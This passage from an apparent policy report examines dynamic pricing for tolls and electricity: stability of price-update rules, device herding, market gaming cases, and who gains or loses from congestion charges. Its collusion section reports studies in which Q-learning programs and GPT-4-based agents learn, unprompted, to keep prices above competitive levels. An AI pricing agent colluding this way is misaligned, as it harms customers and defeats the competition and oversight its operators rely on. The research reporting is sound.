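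The formula also shows when a board should raise a cap. If traffic growth pushes the highest ideal toll from $10 to $11 and the operator's bias stays the same, the best cap also rises by $1. The I-70 Central proposal follows the same logic, though a hand-written formula has no aims of its own and staff chose the $7 figure by judgement.

Bergemann and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and the examples as deliberately simple. The bias in this model only pushes the toll up, so the model gives a maximum but no minimum. An operator that might charge too little would need a different calculation. The model also assumes that the operator knows the ideal toll exactly, which excludes the sensor errors that caused trouble in Florida. Its most serious omission for tolls is that it treats each decision separately, whereas a jam-and-harvest policy does its damage over a whole peak period.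 Each toll under such a policy could be within the best maximum, so a board would also have to limit congestion in the free lanes.

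## How drivers, generators and other algorithms react to the price

A pricing rule can work well for years and then fail because its customers have changed. Take a rule that raises the price whenever demand exceeds capacity:

new price = old price + k × (demand − capacity)

In *Online Electricity Pricing from Frequency Measurements* (2026), the price of electricity follows the imbalance between supply and demand, much as the toll does in the hand-written controller that Pandey and colleagues tested. The grid's frequency shows the imbalance because it falls when demand exceeds supply.

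Suppose demand falls by b units for each extra dollar, and some price would fill the capacity exactly. If the current price is e dollars above that level, demand is b × e below capacity, so the rule cuts the price by k × b × e. The error left after the update is

new error = (1 − kb) × old error

The error dies out only if kb lies between 0 and 2. With k = 0.005, a price that starts $1 too high behaves as follows:

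| Update | Error if b = 100 | Error if b = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| 1 | +$0.50 | −$1.50 |
| 2 | +$0.25 | +$2.25 |
| 3 | +$0.13 | −$3.38 |
| 4 | +$0.06 | +$5.06 |

Both columns use the same rule. When b is 100, each update halves the error. When b is 500, each update overcorrects, so the error changes sign and grows by half in size.

With human customers, b tends to be low, because a driver glances at the sign once and often has no other plan. Software in a car or a home battery can act on every update, and thousands of devices may switch at the same threshold. A rule that was stable with people can therefore become unstable with devices, even if the rule hasn't changed. A step limit keeps the swings small but usually doesn't stop them.

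Lowering k to 0.001 would bring kb back to 0.5 when b is 500. But if most devices then go offline and b drops to 100, kb falls to 0.1 and the rule takes seven updates to halve an error. With one update every five minutes, that is 35 minutes, long enough for a road to jam.

Delay makes the price less stable. If each update uses the demand from one update earlier, kb has to stay below 1, instead of 2, for errors to die out. At kb = 1.5, errors that would have died out with current data grow.

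Running a new rule on past traffic is otherwise a sensible test before approval, but it would miss all of this because recorded demand stays the same whatever price the rule sets. The test in effect assumes that b is zero. Staff would need simulated customers who react to the price, including some who react more strongly than today's customers do.

kb can also fall below its lower limit. Michael Janson and David Levinson changed the tolls on Minnesota's express lanes in field experiments and reported in *HOT or Not* (2014) that more drivers chose the lanes when the toll was higher. Drivers probably took a high toll as a sign of a jam ahead. In the range of tolls where this happens, b is negative, so 1 − kb is greater than 1. A higher toll then attracts more cars, which raises the toll further, until it reaches its maximum or becomes high enough to deter drivers.

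### When many devices follow one price

Electricity researchers have studied this problem more than road engineers have. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyses a market that passes its wholesale price straight to households. The grid company assumes that demand in the next five minutes will equal demand in the last five, and sets the price at the cost of producing the last unit of electricity. Households adjust their demand to that price, and the company uses the adjusted demand to set the next one.

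In the simplest case, supply rises by c megawatts for each extra dollar and demand falls by b. Each update then multiplies the price error by −b/c, so the price settles if b is smaller than c. Roozbehani and colleagues proved more generally that the market is stable if customers' percentage response to price is always smaller than producers'. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and some markets that fail it in its usual form still settle.

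One simulation covered a day with average demand of about 4 gigawatts and a new price every five minutes. When nearly all demand responded to the price, volatility was 51 times as high as in a market where customers didn't see the price. In another simulation, which kept 70% of the unresponsive demand and changed some other assumptions, volatility was 2.3 times as high. A few responsive customers do little harm, so a successful pilot with a few hundred homes is weak evidence that the same pricing would work across a city. Better forecasting from past demand stabilized an unstable market only if the market was just over the limit for stability.

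A more realistic case comes from Belgium, where every minute the grid company, Elia, publishes a price for being out of balance. Energy companies can earn money by being out of balance in the direction that helps the grid. In *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026) added simulated batteries to data from 2023. Each battery charged at full power below one price and discharged at full power above another.

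With 200 megawatts of added batteries, the cost of balancing the grid fell by about 12.5%. Beyond that the batteries increasingly overshot, and Elia had to pay other suppliers to offset the excess. From 450 megawatts the total cost was higher than with no added batteries. The owners still made money at that point, so profit alone wouldn't have given them a reason to stop.

Elia settles accounts on 15-minute averages, which would have hidden much of the problem because the imbalances swung back and forth from minute to minute and cancelled out. To detect such swings, an auditor needs data recorded at intervals no longer than the devices' reaction time.

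The price formula also mattered. Elia's current price can jump when the imbalance passes 25 megawatts, and a single expensive offer can set it. An alternative that averages the prices of the reserves in use produced less extreme prices and had the lowest cost from 300 megawatts upward. Bruninx and colleagues assumed that no battery considers its own effect on the price, which makes the herding worse than it would be with software that did.

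### Why some predicted herds disappear

Engineers have also worried that home batteries will all charge in the cheapest hour of the night and overload the local transformer. In *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, Hirth (2026) argues that most simulations exaggerate this risk because they treat the wholesale price as fixed, no matter how much electricity the batteries buy.

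If the price really is fixed, the calculation is simple. Fifty batteries that each charge at 4 kilowatts add 200 kilowatts in the cheapest hour. If the price responds, heavy charging makes that hour dearer and pushes some batteries into neighbouring hours. This continues until the price is flat across the night, and the extra load on the local transformer at its highest is

s × √(r × E)

E is the energy that all flexible devices in the country take up that night, s is the neighbourhood's share of it, and r is how steeply national demand minus wind and solar power rises on either side of its lowest point. In Hirth's German example, E is 136 gigawatt-hours, and the 50 batteries hold about three millionths of that. If r were 3 gigawatts per hour, the batteries would add about 59 kilowatts instead of 200.

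This seems to contradict the unstable market that Roozbehani and colleagues describe because the two models differ in timing. In Hirth's model, the price already reflects the charging it will cause, as it can when buyers submit their plans to an auction the day before. In the unstable market, the operator announces the price before learning how buyers react.

Hirth's argument also suggests that fixed schedules are less safe than they seem. If a tariff sets a low price from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. every night, regardless of demand, every battery starts charging at full power at 2 a.m. There is still little empirical evidence. Hirth cites one field trial that recorded herding among electric cars and another study in which real-time prices raised individual households' peak demand but had limited effects on the grid.

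An operator that learns how to set prices can itself cause demand and traffic to swing. In *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach*, a simulated ridesharing company revised its fares every 20 minutes. It cut fares to win passengers, but cars ended up in the wrong places and more requests went unmet, so it raised fares again. Demand and traffic speeds rose and fell with the fares. The company's profit was 14% higher than with fixed fares, and average speeds also improved, so its reward did little to discourage the swings.

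Traffic became smoother when a second learning program offered discounts on public transport, because buses and trains took on passengers whenever fares rose. The discounts cost the simulated authority about $6,100 over the three-hour peak, after counting extra ticket revenue and lower emissions. The study graphs the swings but doesn't measure them. Its fare-setter was a private company seeking profit, but an operator with a public goal would still face the delay between a price and its effects.

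### Letting devices bid

One way to avoid repeatedly adjusting the price to find the right one is to collect information in advance on what devices would do at each price. Lynne Kiesling, an economist who has worked on such markets, distinguishes on her blog Knowledge Problem between "prices to devices" and "prices from devices". In the first, a utility sends out a price based on forecasts or on the wholesale market. In the second, thermostats, water heaters and car chargers submit bids, and a market sets the price from them.

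Suppose a power line can carry 500 kilowatts, and lights, cookers and other appliances use 460 kilowatts at any price, leaving 40 for heating. Heaters in cold houses bid 20 cents a kilowatt-hour for 20 kilowatts, others bid 12 cents for 20 kilowatts, and heaters in warm houses bid 7 cents for 30 kilowatts. The market accepts the first two bids and sets the price at 12 cents, and the heaters in warm houses wait five minutes. The program doesn't need a value for k, which could be wrong, because it can calculate from the bids how much demand will switch off before it announces the price.

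The best-known trial took place on and around Washington State's Olympic Peninsula, where the power lines were close to their limits. *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) reports that the trial ran from early 2006 to March 2007 and included 112 homes, as well as water pumps and backup generators. The market cleared every five minutes. Homeowners chose how far their thermostats should favour comfort over savings, and they could override the system.

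The market had to keep the power it drew from outside below a limit, which was 500 kilowatts for part of the year and 750 for another part. It stayed below the limit in all but one of more than 100,000 five-minute intervals. In the exception, demand that did not respond to prices exceeded all the available supply. Hammerstrom and colleagues estimate that the system cut peak demand by 5% under the 750-kilowatt limit and 20% under the 500-kilowatt limit.

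Only about a quarter of the homes paid the five-minute price. Chassin and Kiesling (2008), in *Decentralized Coordination through Digital Technology, Dynamic Pricing, and Customer-Driven Control*, compare them with the other groups:

| Contract | Homes at the start | Estimated saving against the control group | Average use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 30 | 2% | 1.79 kW |
| Higher price at set peak hours | 31 | 30% | 1.42 kW |
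| Five-minute price | 30 | 27% | 2.10 kW |
| Control group, equipment only | 25 | – | 2.12 kW |

The homes on a peak-hour schedule saved slightly more than those on the five-minute price, largely by using less electricity. The five-minute group used almost as much as the control group but bought it when it was cheaper, and its peak demand fell by 15 to 17%. A utility that mainly wants conservation could reasonably pick the simpler schedule. The five-minute market is more useful for keeping a particular line within its limit.

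Some conditions of the trial favoured the idea. The homes were not all on one power line, but the project treated them as if they were, and it simulated most of the generators that sold into the market. Households also couldn't lose money. Each received an account of real cash, paid for electricity from it and kept what was left, so the trial didn't test how people react to a frightening bill. Even under these conditions, heating was concentrated in the early hours, when electricity was cheap. During the period with the 500-kilowatt limit, the highest average demand from heating and cooling in homes with five-minute pricing was 0.9 kilowatts per home, compared with an estimated 0.8 without the changing price.

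Kiesling argues that such markets correct themselves because a rising price reduces demand. That is a fair reading of the trial, in which thermostats followed the project's own bidding formula. The argument applies less clearly to bidders who choose their own strategies, since they have a reason to submit misleading bids.

### Gaming the rule

A case from Austria shows how much one misleading offer can cost. In 2024 the country's grid suddenly had too much power, and the grid company APG needed suppliers to cut their output or charge batteries. *Millionenbetrug an österreichischer Strombörse* (Groll, 2026) reports that APG had to accept the last offer available, at €15,000 per megawatt-hour, and that this offer set the price for every other supplier too. The highest prices in ordinary long-term trading are currently around €170 per megawatt-hour.

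The energy regulator, E-Control, concluded two years later that the company had placed the offer with abusive intent and that the flexible capacity it described did not exist. Foreign suppliers had to balance the grid instead, at an extra cost of about €5 million. The fine was €200,000, or 4% of that cost, and was not yet final in November 2026. Groll reports that customers paid the €5 million through their network charges, and that neither APG nor E-Control would name the company, which is still on the list of approved suppliers.

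The program that computed the price followed its rules. The offer also matched the ceiling that European rules set for such bids at the time, so a price cap alone would not have exposed it. Checking that the capacity existed before accepting offers from it would have been more useful.

American cases involve more elaborate uses of the rules. In 2013 a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay $410 million over its bidding in California and the Midwest. FERC said the company had offered power from uneconomic plants at prices low enough for the market to select them. The bids were real offers, but their purpose was to trigger market rules that guaranteed payment for starting and running those plants, at rates well above the actual cost.

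A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, exploited a program that paid customers to use less power. Such programs estimate what a customer would otherwise have used, usually from past consumption. FERC's investigators found that the mill had turned down its own generators while the program was measuring its normal use, so it bought far more power from the grid than it usually did. If a mill normally draws 10 megawatts from the grid but draws 50 during the measurement, it can later collect payment for a 40-megawatt reduction by returning to 10. Rumford agreed in 2013 to pay a $10 million penalty and return $2.8 million.

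This trick matters especially for a learned policy. The mill faced a single measurement period, but a policy that keeps learning measures customers every day, so they always have a reason to distort their behavior to influence what it learns.

Kareem Amin, Afshin Rostamizadeh and Umar Syed formally studied how buyers can refuse prices to get lower ones later in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013). For example, a delivery company might value each fast trip at $6, while the operator starts at $5, cuts the price by $1 after each refusal and keeps the first price that the company accepts. Over 100 trips, the company gains $100 if it accepts at once. If it refuses three times and then pays $2 per trip, it gains $388 (97 × $4), and the operator's revenue falls from $500 to $194.

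Amin and colleagues prove that if the buyer cares about future bargains as much as present ones, no pricing algorithm can bring the seller's average loss towards zero. The seller can do well only if the buyer is less patient. Their model has a single buyer. One driver among thousands can't manipulate a toll this way, but a robotaxi company or a navigation app that directs thousands of cars might. An operator can remove much of the incentive to manipulate the price by basing each large customer's future prices on what it learns from other customers, never on that customer's own behaviour.

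Drivers also exploit rules when the reward is obvious. Singapore's road charges used to change abruptly at set times, and some motorists sped up or slowed down near the gantries to get the lower rate. In 2003 the transport authority added short periods with intermediate charges, so drivers had less to gain from arriving a minute earlier or later. Elia is considering a similar fix for the sudden jump in its balancing price.

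### How pricing algorithms learn to collude

Gaming usually requires someone to find a weakness in the operator's rule. Sellers can also raise prices by no longer competing with one another, and learning algorithms can start doing this without being instructed to.

Suppose two power plants each produce electricity at $20 per megawatt-hour and sell 50 megawatt-hours a round at $30, for a profit of $500 each. If the first plant cuts its price to $29 and takes all the sales, it earns $900 that round. If the second responds by charging $21 for the next ten rounds and the first has to match it, each earns only $50 a round. The first plant then makes $1,400 over eleven rounds, compared with $5,500 if it had kept its price at $30. Once each seller has learned to expect such a response, both keep prices high without discussing it.

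Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple learning programs find this pattern. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the program keeps a table of the expected profit from each price in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest expected profit, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table based on what it earns.

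Each of the two sellers in the experiment had 15 possible prices, and the situation consisted of the prices both had charged in the previous round. Each program's table therefore had 3,375 entries, one for each combination of situation and new price. A table like this can represent a threat, because the program can learn to respond differently to a rival that cut its price than to one that kept it.

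In most of the experiments, the programs earned 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over normal competition. With four sellers, they still earned more than half of it. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then gradually rose back. The programs received no instruction to collude and couldn't send each other messages.

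Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The agents soon charged prices above the competitive level, although their instructions said only to pursue long-term profit. Small changes in wording had a large effect. Prices were lower, though still above that level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. Agents that charged more also wrote more often about avoiding a price war. A harmless-looking sentence about protecting profits could therefore make a company's agent collude, and an investigator would find nothing resembling an agreement in the instructions.

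### The RealPage case

The best-known legal case is more about people and shared data than about algorithms learning independently. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that it collected confidential information about rents and leases from competing landlords and used it to recommend prices to all of them. RealPage denied that its product broke the law. In December 2024, the White House's economic advisers estimated that such software cost tenants in affected apartments an average of $70 a month.

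RealPage agreed to settle with the US Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. Under the proposed terms, its software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and the company may train its models on such data only if the data is at least a year old. RealPage must also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. In separate private lawsuits, more than two dozen property companies agreed to pay over $141 million in total.

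The settlement covers data pooling, which is easier to prohibit than learning by the software. American law on price-fixing generally requires an agreement between competitors, and landlords who knowingly feed private data into one system come fairly close to making one. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had each bought the same pricing software. The plaintiffs no longer claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. Two sellers whose separate programs learn to avoid a price war would be still harder to prosecute, even if customers paid just as much.

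### From the laboratory to a public market

Critics have good arguments that the experiments overstate the danger. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. In an electricity market that clears every five minutes, that would take eight years, with large losses from random prices during that time. Training in a simulator avoids the wait, but it works only if the simulated rivals resemble the real ones.

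Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, also object that most experiments give every seller the same learning settings. Real competitors would choose different ones, and when they varied the settings in their own experiments, high profits for everyone became difficult to reach. But they also found that a somewhat more complex program could overcome this problem by modelling how its rivals behave and learning to exploit that behaviour. Because this can raise profits across the market, the rivals have little reason to object.

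Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found suggestive evidence of collusion among German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. Grondin and colleagues point out that such studies can't separate collusion from better pricing, since a station may install a better model of demand at the same time as a program that learns. The laboratory results establish that collusion without agreement is possible but not how common it is, and the petrol study is the stronger reason for concern.

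A public operator faces this problem mainly from the companies that bid into its market. Electricity markets make collusion easier because the same few sellers bid against each other every five minutes and the price is public. A large seller may also be able to raise the price without colluding. In the earlier example of a town that needs 85 megawatts, the first gas plant offered power at $30 and the next one at $80. The first plant could ask for $79 and still run, and a learning program would probably discover this by trial and error.

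In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin simulated batteries that used simple learning programs to buy and sell electricity. The programs quickly settled on behaviour that looked collusive. The researchers attributed this more to the programs having stopped exploring too early than to sophisticated threats. They also found that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the programs were still learning. If they are right, mediocre software could cause collusive prices, and a search for sophisticated strategies would miss the cause.

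The design of an auction also affects whether algorithms compete. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz had learning programs bid to buy an item. The programs learned to bid too low when winners paid their own bid, but competed when winners paid the second-highest bid. Telling bidders afterwards the lowest bid that would have won restored competition in the first kind of auction. This goes against the usual advice to give potential colluders as little information as possible, so a public body should test its disclosure rules against learning bidders before adopting them.

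The law often requires the pricing rule to be published, and customers deserve to see it, but bidders can then see which threshold to aim for. Secrecy would offer limited protection, since a learning program can work out the formula from enough prices. The responsible body is probably better off publishing the rule after paying outsiders to attack it in simulation, using bidders that adapt.

The public operator's own pricing program could also collude. If a city and a private company ran parallel toll roads, each with tolls set by a learning program, and the city program's reward included revenue, both programs might learn that keeping tolls high earns more than competing for each other's traffic. Taking revenue out of the reward would remove the city program's incentive to collude.

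Markets generally limit how much capacity a single owner can control, but fifty small battery owners may hand their bidding to the same firm. If that firm's software maximises their combined profit, they act as one large seller, even though ownership records list them separately. Bidders should therefore have to declare who runs their software, and limits on market share should count all the capacity that one program controls.

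## Who pays more and who gains

Even a price that works as intended takes money from some people to save time for others. *Advancing Tolling Equity for Caltrans* (Moeinaddini, 2025), a research review for California's transport department, found no agreed framework for measuring a toll's fairness, which makes it hard to compare one road with another. A flat toll treats similar drivers alike, which planners call horizontal equity, but it can still fail on vertical equity, which takes account of what people can afford.

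### Three tests of a fair price

The simplest test is the share of income that a person pays:

burden = yearly payments / yearly income

A driver who pays a $9 charge on 240 days a year spends $2,160. That is 7.2% of a $30,000 income and 1.4% of a $150,000 income. The gap is usually narrower because poorer households drive less. Moeinaddini cites an older projection for the Seattle area in which several highways charge $2 each way. A household at the poverty line would spend $772 a year, or 4.4% of its income, and a median household $1,266, or 1.8%. But a low-income driver who regularly used the tolled roads could spend $2,600, or 15% of their income.

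Burden ignores what people get for their money. A test of welfare includes it:

gain = v × hours saved − payments + rebate

Here v is the value of an hour to the driver. Suppose the richer driver pays the $9 charge on all 240 days and the poorer one makes half as many trips. Together they pay $3,240. If the responsible body splits this equally between them, each gets $1,620 back, so the poorer driver gains $540 in money and the richer one loses $540.

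The charge also saves time. If it saves three minutes a trip, and an hour is worth half of each driver's hourly wage (a common rule of thumb in transport studies), the full comparison is:

| | Income of $30,000 | Income of $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | $1,080 | $2,160 |
| Burden before any rebate | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Value of time saved | $45 | $450 |
| Gain without a rebate | −$1,035 | −$1,710 |
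| Gain with an equal rebate | +$585 | −$90 |

The agency can pay this rebate without knowing anyone's income. The rebate favours the poorer driver only because that driver makes fewer trips. A poorer driver who had to make all 240 trips would just get their money back. In this example, the poorer driver gains money only if more than two-thirds of the revenue is left to share after running costs.

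A responsible body can also limit the gap between groups:

|burden of group A − burden of group B| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference it will accept. Before the rebate, the gap between the two drivers is 2.16 percentage points. After it, the poorer driver's net payment is −1.8% of income and the richer driver's is 0.36%, so the gap is 2.16 points again, this time in the poorer driver's favour. A limit of two points would reject the charge in both cases. A board that wants to protect poorer drivers should therefore limit the gap in one direction only. It should also check welfare separately, because a price that makes every group equally worse off has no gap at all.

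### New York's $9 charge

In January 2025, New York City began charging most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekends. The charge is 75% lower at other hours. It follows a fixed schedule, so no software decides it, but it has still produced some of the best evidence on who gains when a city charges for some roads and leaves the rest free.

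In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) measured traffic speeds from anonymised Google Maps trips. They used data from other large US cities to estimate how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the charge, a method known as synthetic control. With a simple before-and-after comparison, they could have mistaken the effect of a mild winter or a weak economy for that of the charge.

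Speeds inside the zone rose by 11%. The increase was 15% in the first four months and fell to 10% afterwards, probably because some drivers returned once they learned the roads were faster. Cook and colleagues detected no effect on fine-particle pollution, on spending in shops and restaurants, or on the number of visitors to the area.

Speeds also rose on roads outside the zone, where opponents had predicted the charge would push traffic. For each stretch of road, Cook and colleagues calculated what share of its drivers also drove in the zone on the same trip. If that share is half and trips to the zone fall by 10%, the road loses 5% of its cars. On a road close to jamming, removing a few cars speeds up all the others considerably. Speeds rose by 6.4% where the share was 80–100%, as in the tunnels into Manhattan, and by 1 to 1.5% on highways and other main roads where it was below 20%.

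The small gains add up because there are so many untolled trips. An earlier set of slides, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, in *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, used data up to June 2025 and gave these daily totals for private cars:

| | Trips into the zone | All other trips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trips | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Hours saved | 12,780 | 89,930 |
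| Average charge | $7.90 | None |
| Drivers' gain, at $40 an hour | −$1.7 million | +$3.6 million |

Drivers save nearly three minutes on each trip into the zone and about 12 seconds on each other trip. Jalopnik's *Manhattan's Congestion Pricing Also Slashed Drive Times In The Suburbs* reports similar estimates of three minutes and eight seconds. Before counting any benefit from the revenue, the average driver entering the zone benefits only if they value an hour at $169 or more. For all drivers together, the break-even value is $21 an hour.

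Most of the time savings therefore go to people who pay nothing. Rewarding an operator only for speeds inside the zone would leave out most of the charge's benefit, just as Colorado's federal speed standard would leave out the jammed free lanes in the Dallas simulation.

Cook and colleagues found that traffic speeds improved in neighbourhoods at all income levels. According to a summary by the Public Policy Institute (2025) in Portugal, an earlier version of the study found the largest gains in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, where the typical household income is about $44,500. This is reassuring, but it describes a neighbourhood's roads rather than the people who drive on them, and a highway through a poor district may mostly carry commuters from a rich one.

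Ren, Ji and Chow (2025), in *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing*, modelled where people travel and how they get there. They estimated that the congestion charge costs travellers about $240 million a year by making places harder or more expensive to reach. The losses were concentrated in Upper Manhattan, Brooklyn and Hudson County, New Jersey, among people who could not easily switch to public transport or go somewhere else.

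Ren and colleagues calculate that either fare subsidies of about $136 million a year or a half-minute cut in the wait for public transport would make up for the total loss of New York City's residents. The transport authority's projected net revenue of $450 million a year would more than cover that loss. Leaving no group or county worse off would require both subsidies of $100–300 million and waits one to two minutes shorter.

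### Who can avoid the charge

A charge costs people less if they can change their plans. Ater, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Road Pricing under Heterogeneity*, studied nearly 10,000 Israeli drivers between November 2019 and November 2021. Nordqvist (2026) describes the experiment in *Travel choices and toll revenue shape the gains from congestion pricing*. The researchers monitored each driver for six months, then gave them a virtual budget and deducted a charge for every kilometre, which depended on the time and place. Drivers received whatever was left in cash. Because people joined at different dates, the researchers could compare drivers who already faced charges with those still in the monitoring stage.

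The charges reduced driving at congested times and places. Some people made fewer trips, and others left earlier or later. Drivers with flexible schedules or good public transport adjusted more easily. Income doesn't measure this flexibility, so a discount for low earners would not help a better-paid hospital worker with a fixed shift and no bus.

Ater and colleagues then modelled a charging system for the district around Tel Aviv. If all the revenue went back to the public, the gain in welfare would be comparable to the gain from adding a lane to every highway in the area, before construction costs. The revenue would also be enough to compensate everyone who lost out. The size of the gain is uncertain because the participants were volunteers, part of the experiment took place during the pandemic, and spending down a budget may feel different from paying a bill. The finding about flexibility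 is more likely to apply elsewhere.

The Israeli government is planning to charge drivers in the Tel Aviv area, without cash rebates. The Jerusalem Post reports a cap of 37.5 shekels a day and expected revenue of 1.4 billion shekels a year. Half would go to expanding public transport, and the rest would help pay for a metro. Drivers who live near an improved bus route would benefit fairly soon, while those waiting for the metro would pay for years first.

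### Dynamic tolls on a real highway

Interstate 405 near Seattle has express lanes whose toll changes every five minutes under a hand-written formula. In 2019 it ranged from 75 cents to $10. Cook and Li (2023), in *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*, linked every toll paid that year to the typical income of the driver's neighbourhood. They then modelled the southbound morning commute with the actual tolls and with the same number of lanes all free. The last two columns are daily totals for each group:

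| Neighbourhood income | Average toll | Travel time saved | Gain before sharing revenue | Gain after sharing revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | $1.30 | 2.3 minutes | −$3,995 | +$4,998 |
| Second quarter | $0.76 | 1.4 minutes | −$7,419 | +$1,902 |
| Third quarter | $0.59 | 1.0 minute | −$8,772 | +$601 |
| Highest quarter | $0.46 | 0.8 minutes | −$8,877 | +$1,027 |

Drivers from the poorest neighbourhoods paid the most and also gained the most, largely because of where they live. They tend to make longer trips, on which the express lanes save a lot of time without charging proportionally more. Those who lost out were mostly richer drivers making short trips, who met more traffic in the free lanes and had little use for the express ones. About 81% of the total gain came from drivers being able to decide on the day, after seeing the traffic, whether to pay for the express lanes.

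Cook and Li conclude that tolling benefits drivers at every income level, but that conclusion depends on the last column, which assumes the state divides the revenue equally among them. Without that money, all four groups are worse off than with free lanes. The model also leaves out carpools and any extra congestion on other roads.

Cook and Li also simulated discounts for drivers from the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods. Half-price tolls attracted more of them into the express lanes at the busiest times, which slowed everyone down, and total revenue fell by about $10,500 a day. The poorer drivers themselves ended up $1,079 a day worse off, counting their share of the lost revenue. A flat discount of $2 a trip left them $399 better off. (Cook and Li write that both discounts harmed the drivers they were meant to help, but their figures show this only for the half-price toll.)

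If the state keeps the revenue, the result reverses, and drivers from the poorest neighbourhoods gain $1,442 a day from half-price tolls and $2,526 from the flat discount. Toll agencies seldom share revenue with drivers, so the practical case for discounts is stronger than Cook and Li's main results suggest. A lower cap on tolls does not always help poorer drivers. Cook and Li found that raising the maximum from $10 to $12 would benefit all four income groups, because it would keep traffic moving at the busiest times and barely change the average toll.

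The I-405 formula is designed around speed. A learned policy with a different goal could distribute the gains quite differently. *Equitable Dynamic Pricing for Express Lanes*, from North Carolina A&T, used reinforcement learning in simulations to set tolls for various goals, and the choice of toll changed how much delay each group of travellers faced. Some tolls skewed the benefits heavily towards people who were already well off. A jam-and-harvest policy clearly tends to do this, since only those who can afford the toll escape the jam.

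Location is worth checking as well as income. In the ridesharing simulation from *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach*, the benefits of public-transport discounts varied across the city. This unevenness most affected travellers who placed a low value on their time, because they responded most to the discounts.

### Who gains from real-time electricity prices

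With electricity, the effect of a changing price depends on when people use power:

change in bill = sum over all hours of (real-time price − flat price) × electricity used

Suppose two homes each use 15 kilowatt-hours a day and pay a flat 20 cents for each, or $3.00 a day. The supplier switches to 10 cents off-peak and 40 cents at peak times. One home uses 12 of its kilowatt-hours off-peak and now pays $2.40. The other, which has electric heating, uses only 8 off-peak and pays $3.60. The supplier still collects $6.00 from the two homes, so the 60 cents the first home saves is paid by the second.

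Michael Cahana and colleagues (2022) studied Spain, where real-time electricity prices became the default for many households in 2015. They found that the switch was slightly regressive, costing poorer households relatively more. An important reason was that poorer households relied more on electric heating, which raised their electricity use in winter, when prices were higher.

Scott Burger and colleagues (2020) applied alternative electricity tariffs to meter readings from more than 100,000 customers around Chicago. On average, low-income customers would have paid more under tariffs that reflected costs more accurately. But varying the fixed charge between customers could prevent this while keeping nearly all the efficiency gains.

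Averages by income can also hide the effect on people who can't cut their electricity use or shift it to cheaper hours, such as those who need air conditioning for medical reasons. In a trial of higher peak prices in the southwestern United States, Lee White and Nicole Sintov (2020) found that bills rose more for households with elderly or disabled members than for others.

These studies found modest average effects under ordinary conditions. Texas households billed at wholesale prices in February 2021 faced much larger increases. Most of the studies also predate the spread of home batteries. Households that can afford a battery can now avoid expensive hours automatically, which could widen the gap between them and households that can't.

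### Whether somebody always has to lose

A Pareto improvement makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Kang and Dworczak (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Pricing*, prove that selling priority can't achieve this, even if the revenue is shared out, when there are only two tiers (a paid fast one and a free slow one) and giving some people better service lowers average quality.

An example shows why. Suppose everyone waits 10 minutes. A paid lane cuts the wait to 4 minutes for half of the people and raises it to 18 for the other half, so the average rises to 11. For someone undecided between the two lanes, the fee must equal the value of the 14 minutes that the fast lane saves over the slow one. Sharing the revenue equally gives everyone half the fee, worth 7 minutes to this person. In the slow lane, they wait 8 minutes longer and receive the equivalent of 7. In the fast lane, they save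 6 minutes, pay the equivalent of 14 and get back 7. Either way, they lose the value of one minute, which is the increase in the average wait.

A third tier solves the problem by letting people in the middle keep their current wait for free. Suppose that out of 100 people, 10 pay $5 to wait 4 minutes, 10 accept $1 to wait 18, and 80 still wait 10 minutes for free. The fast tier makes sense for anyone who values a minute at more than 83 cents, and the slow tier for anyone who values it at less than 12.5 cents. The fees raise $50 and the compensation costs $10. Dividing the remaining $40 equally gives everyone another 40 cents, so all 100 people are better off, even though the average wait rises slightly.

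Most express-lane roads have only two tiers. A toll that prevents severe congestion can raise the average quality of the whole road, free lanes included, so Kang and Dworczak's result doesn't count against all of these roads. In *Can Tolling Help Everyone?* (2019), Hall estimated that pricing half of a highway's lanes could leave nobody worse off and produce a gain of $1,740 per road user per year.

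A toll agency can find out which case applies to its road by measuring how many cars get through all the lanes, free and tolled, and how fast they travel. In the years after tolling began on I-405, average flow rose by about 5% in the free lanes and by a third in the former carpool lanes. The state also added a lane in that time, so Cook and Li couldn't tell how much of the increase the toll caused.

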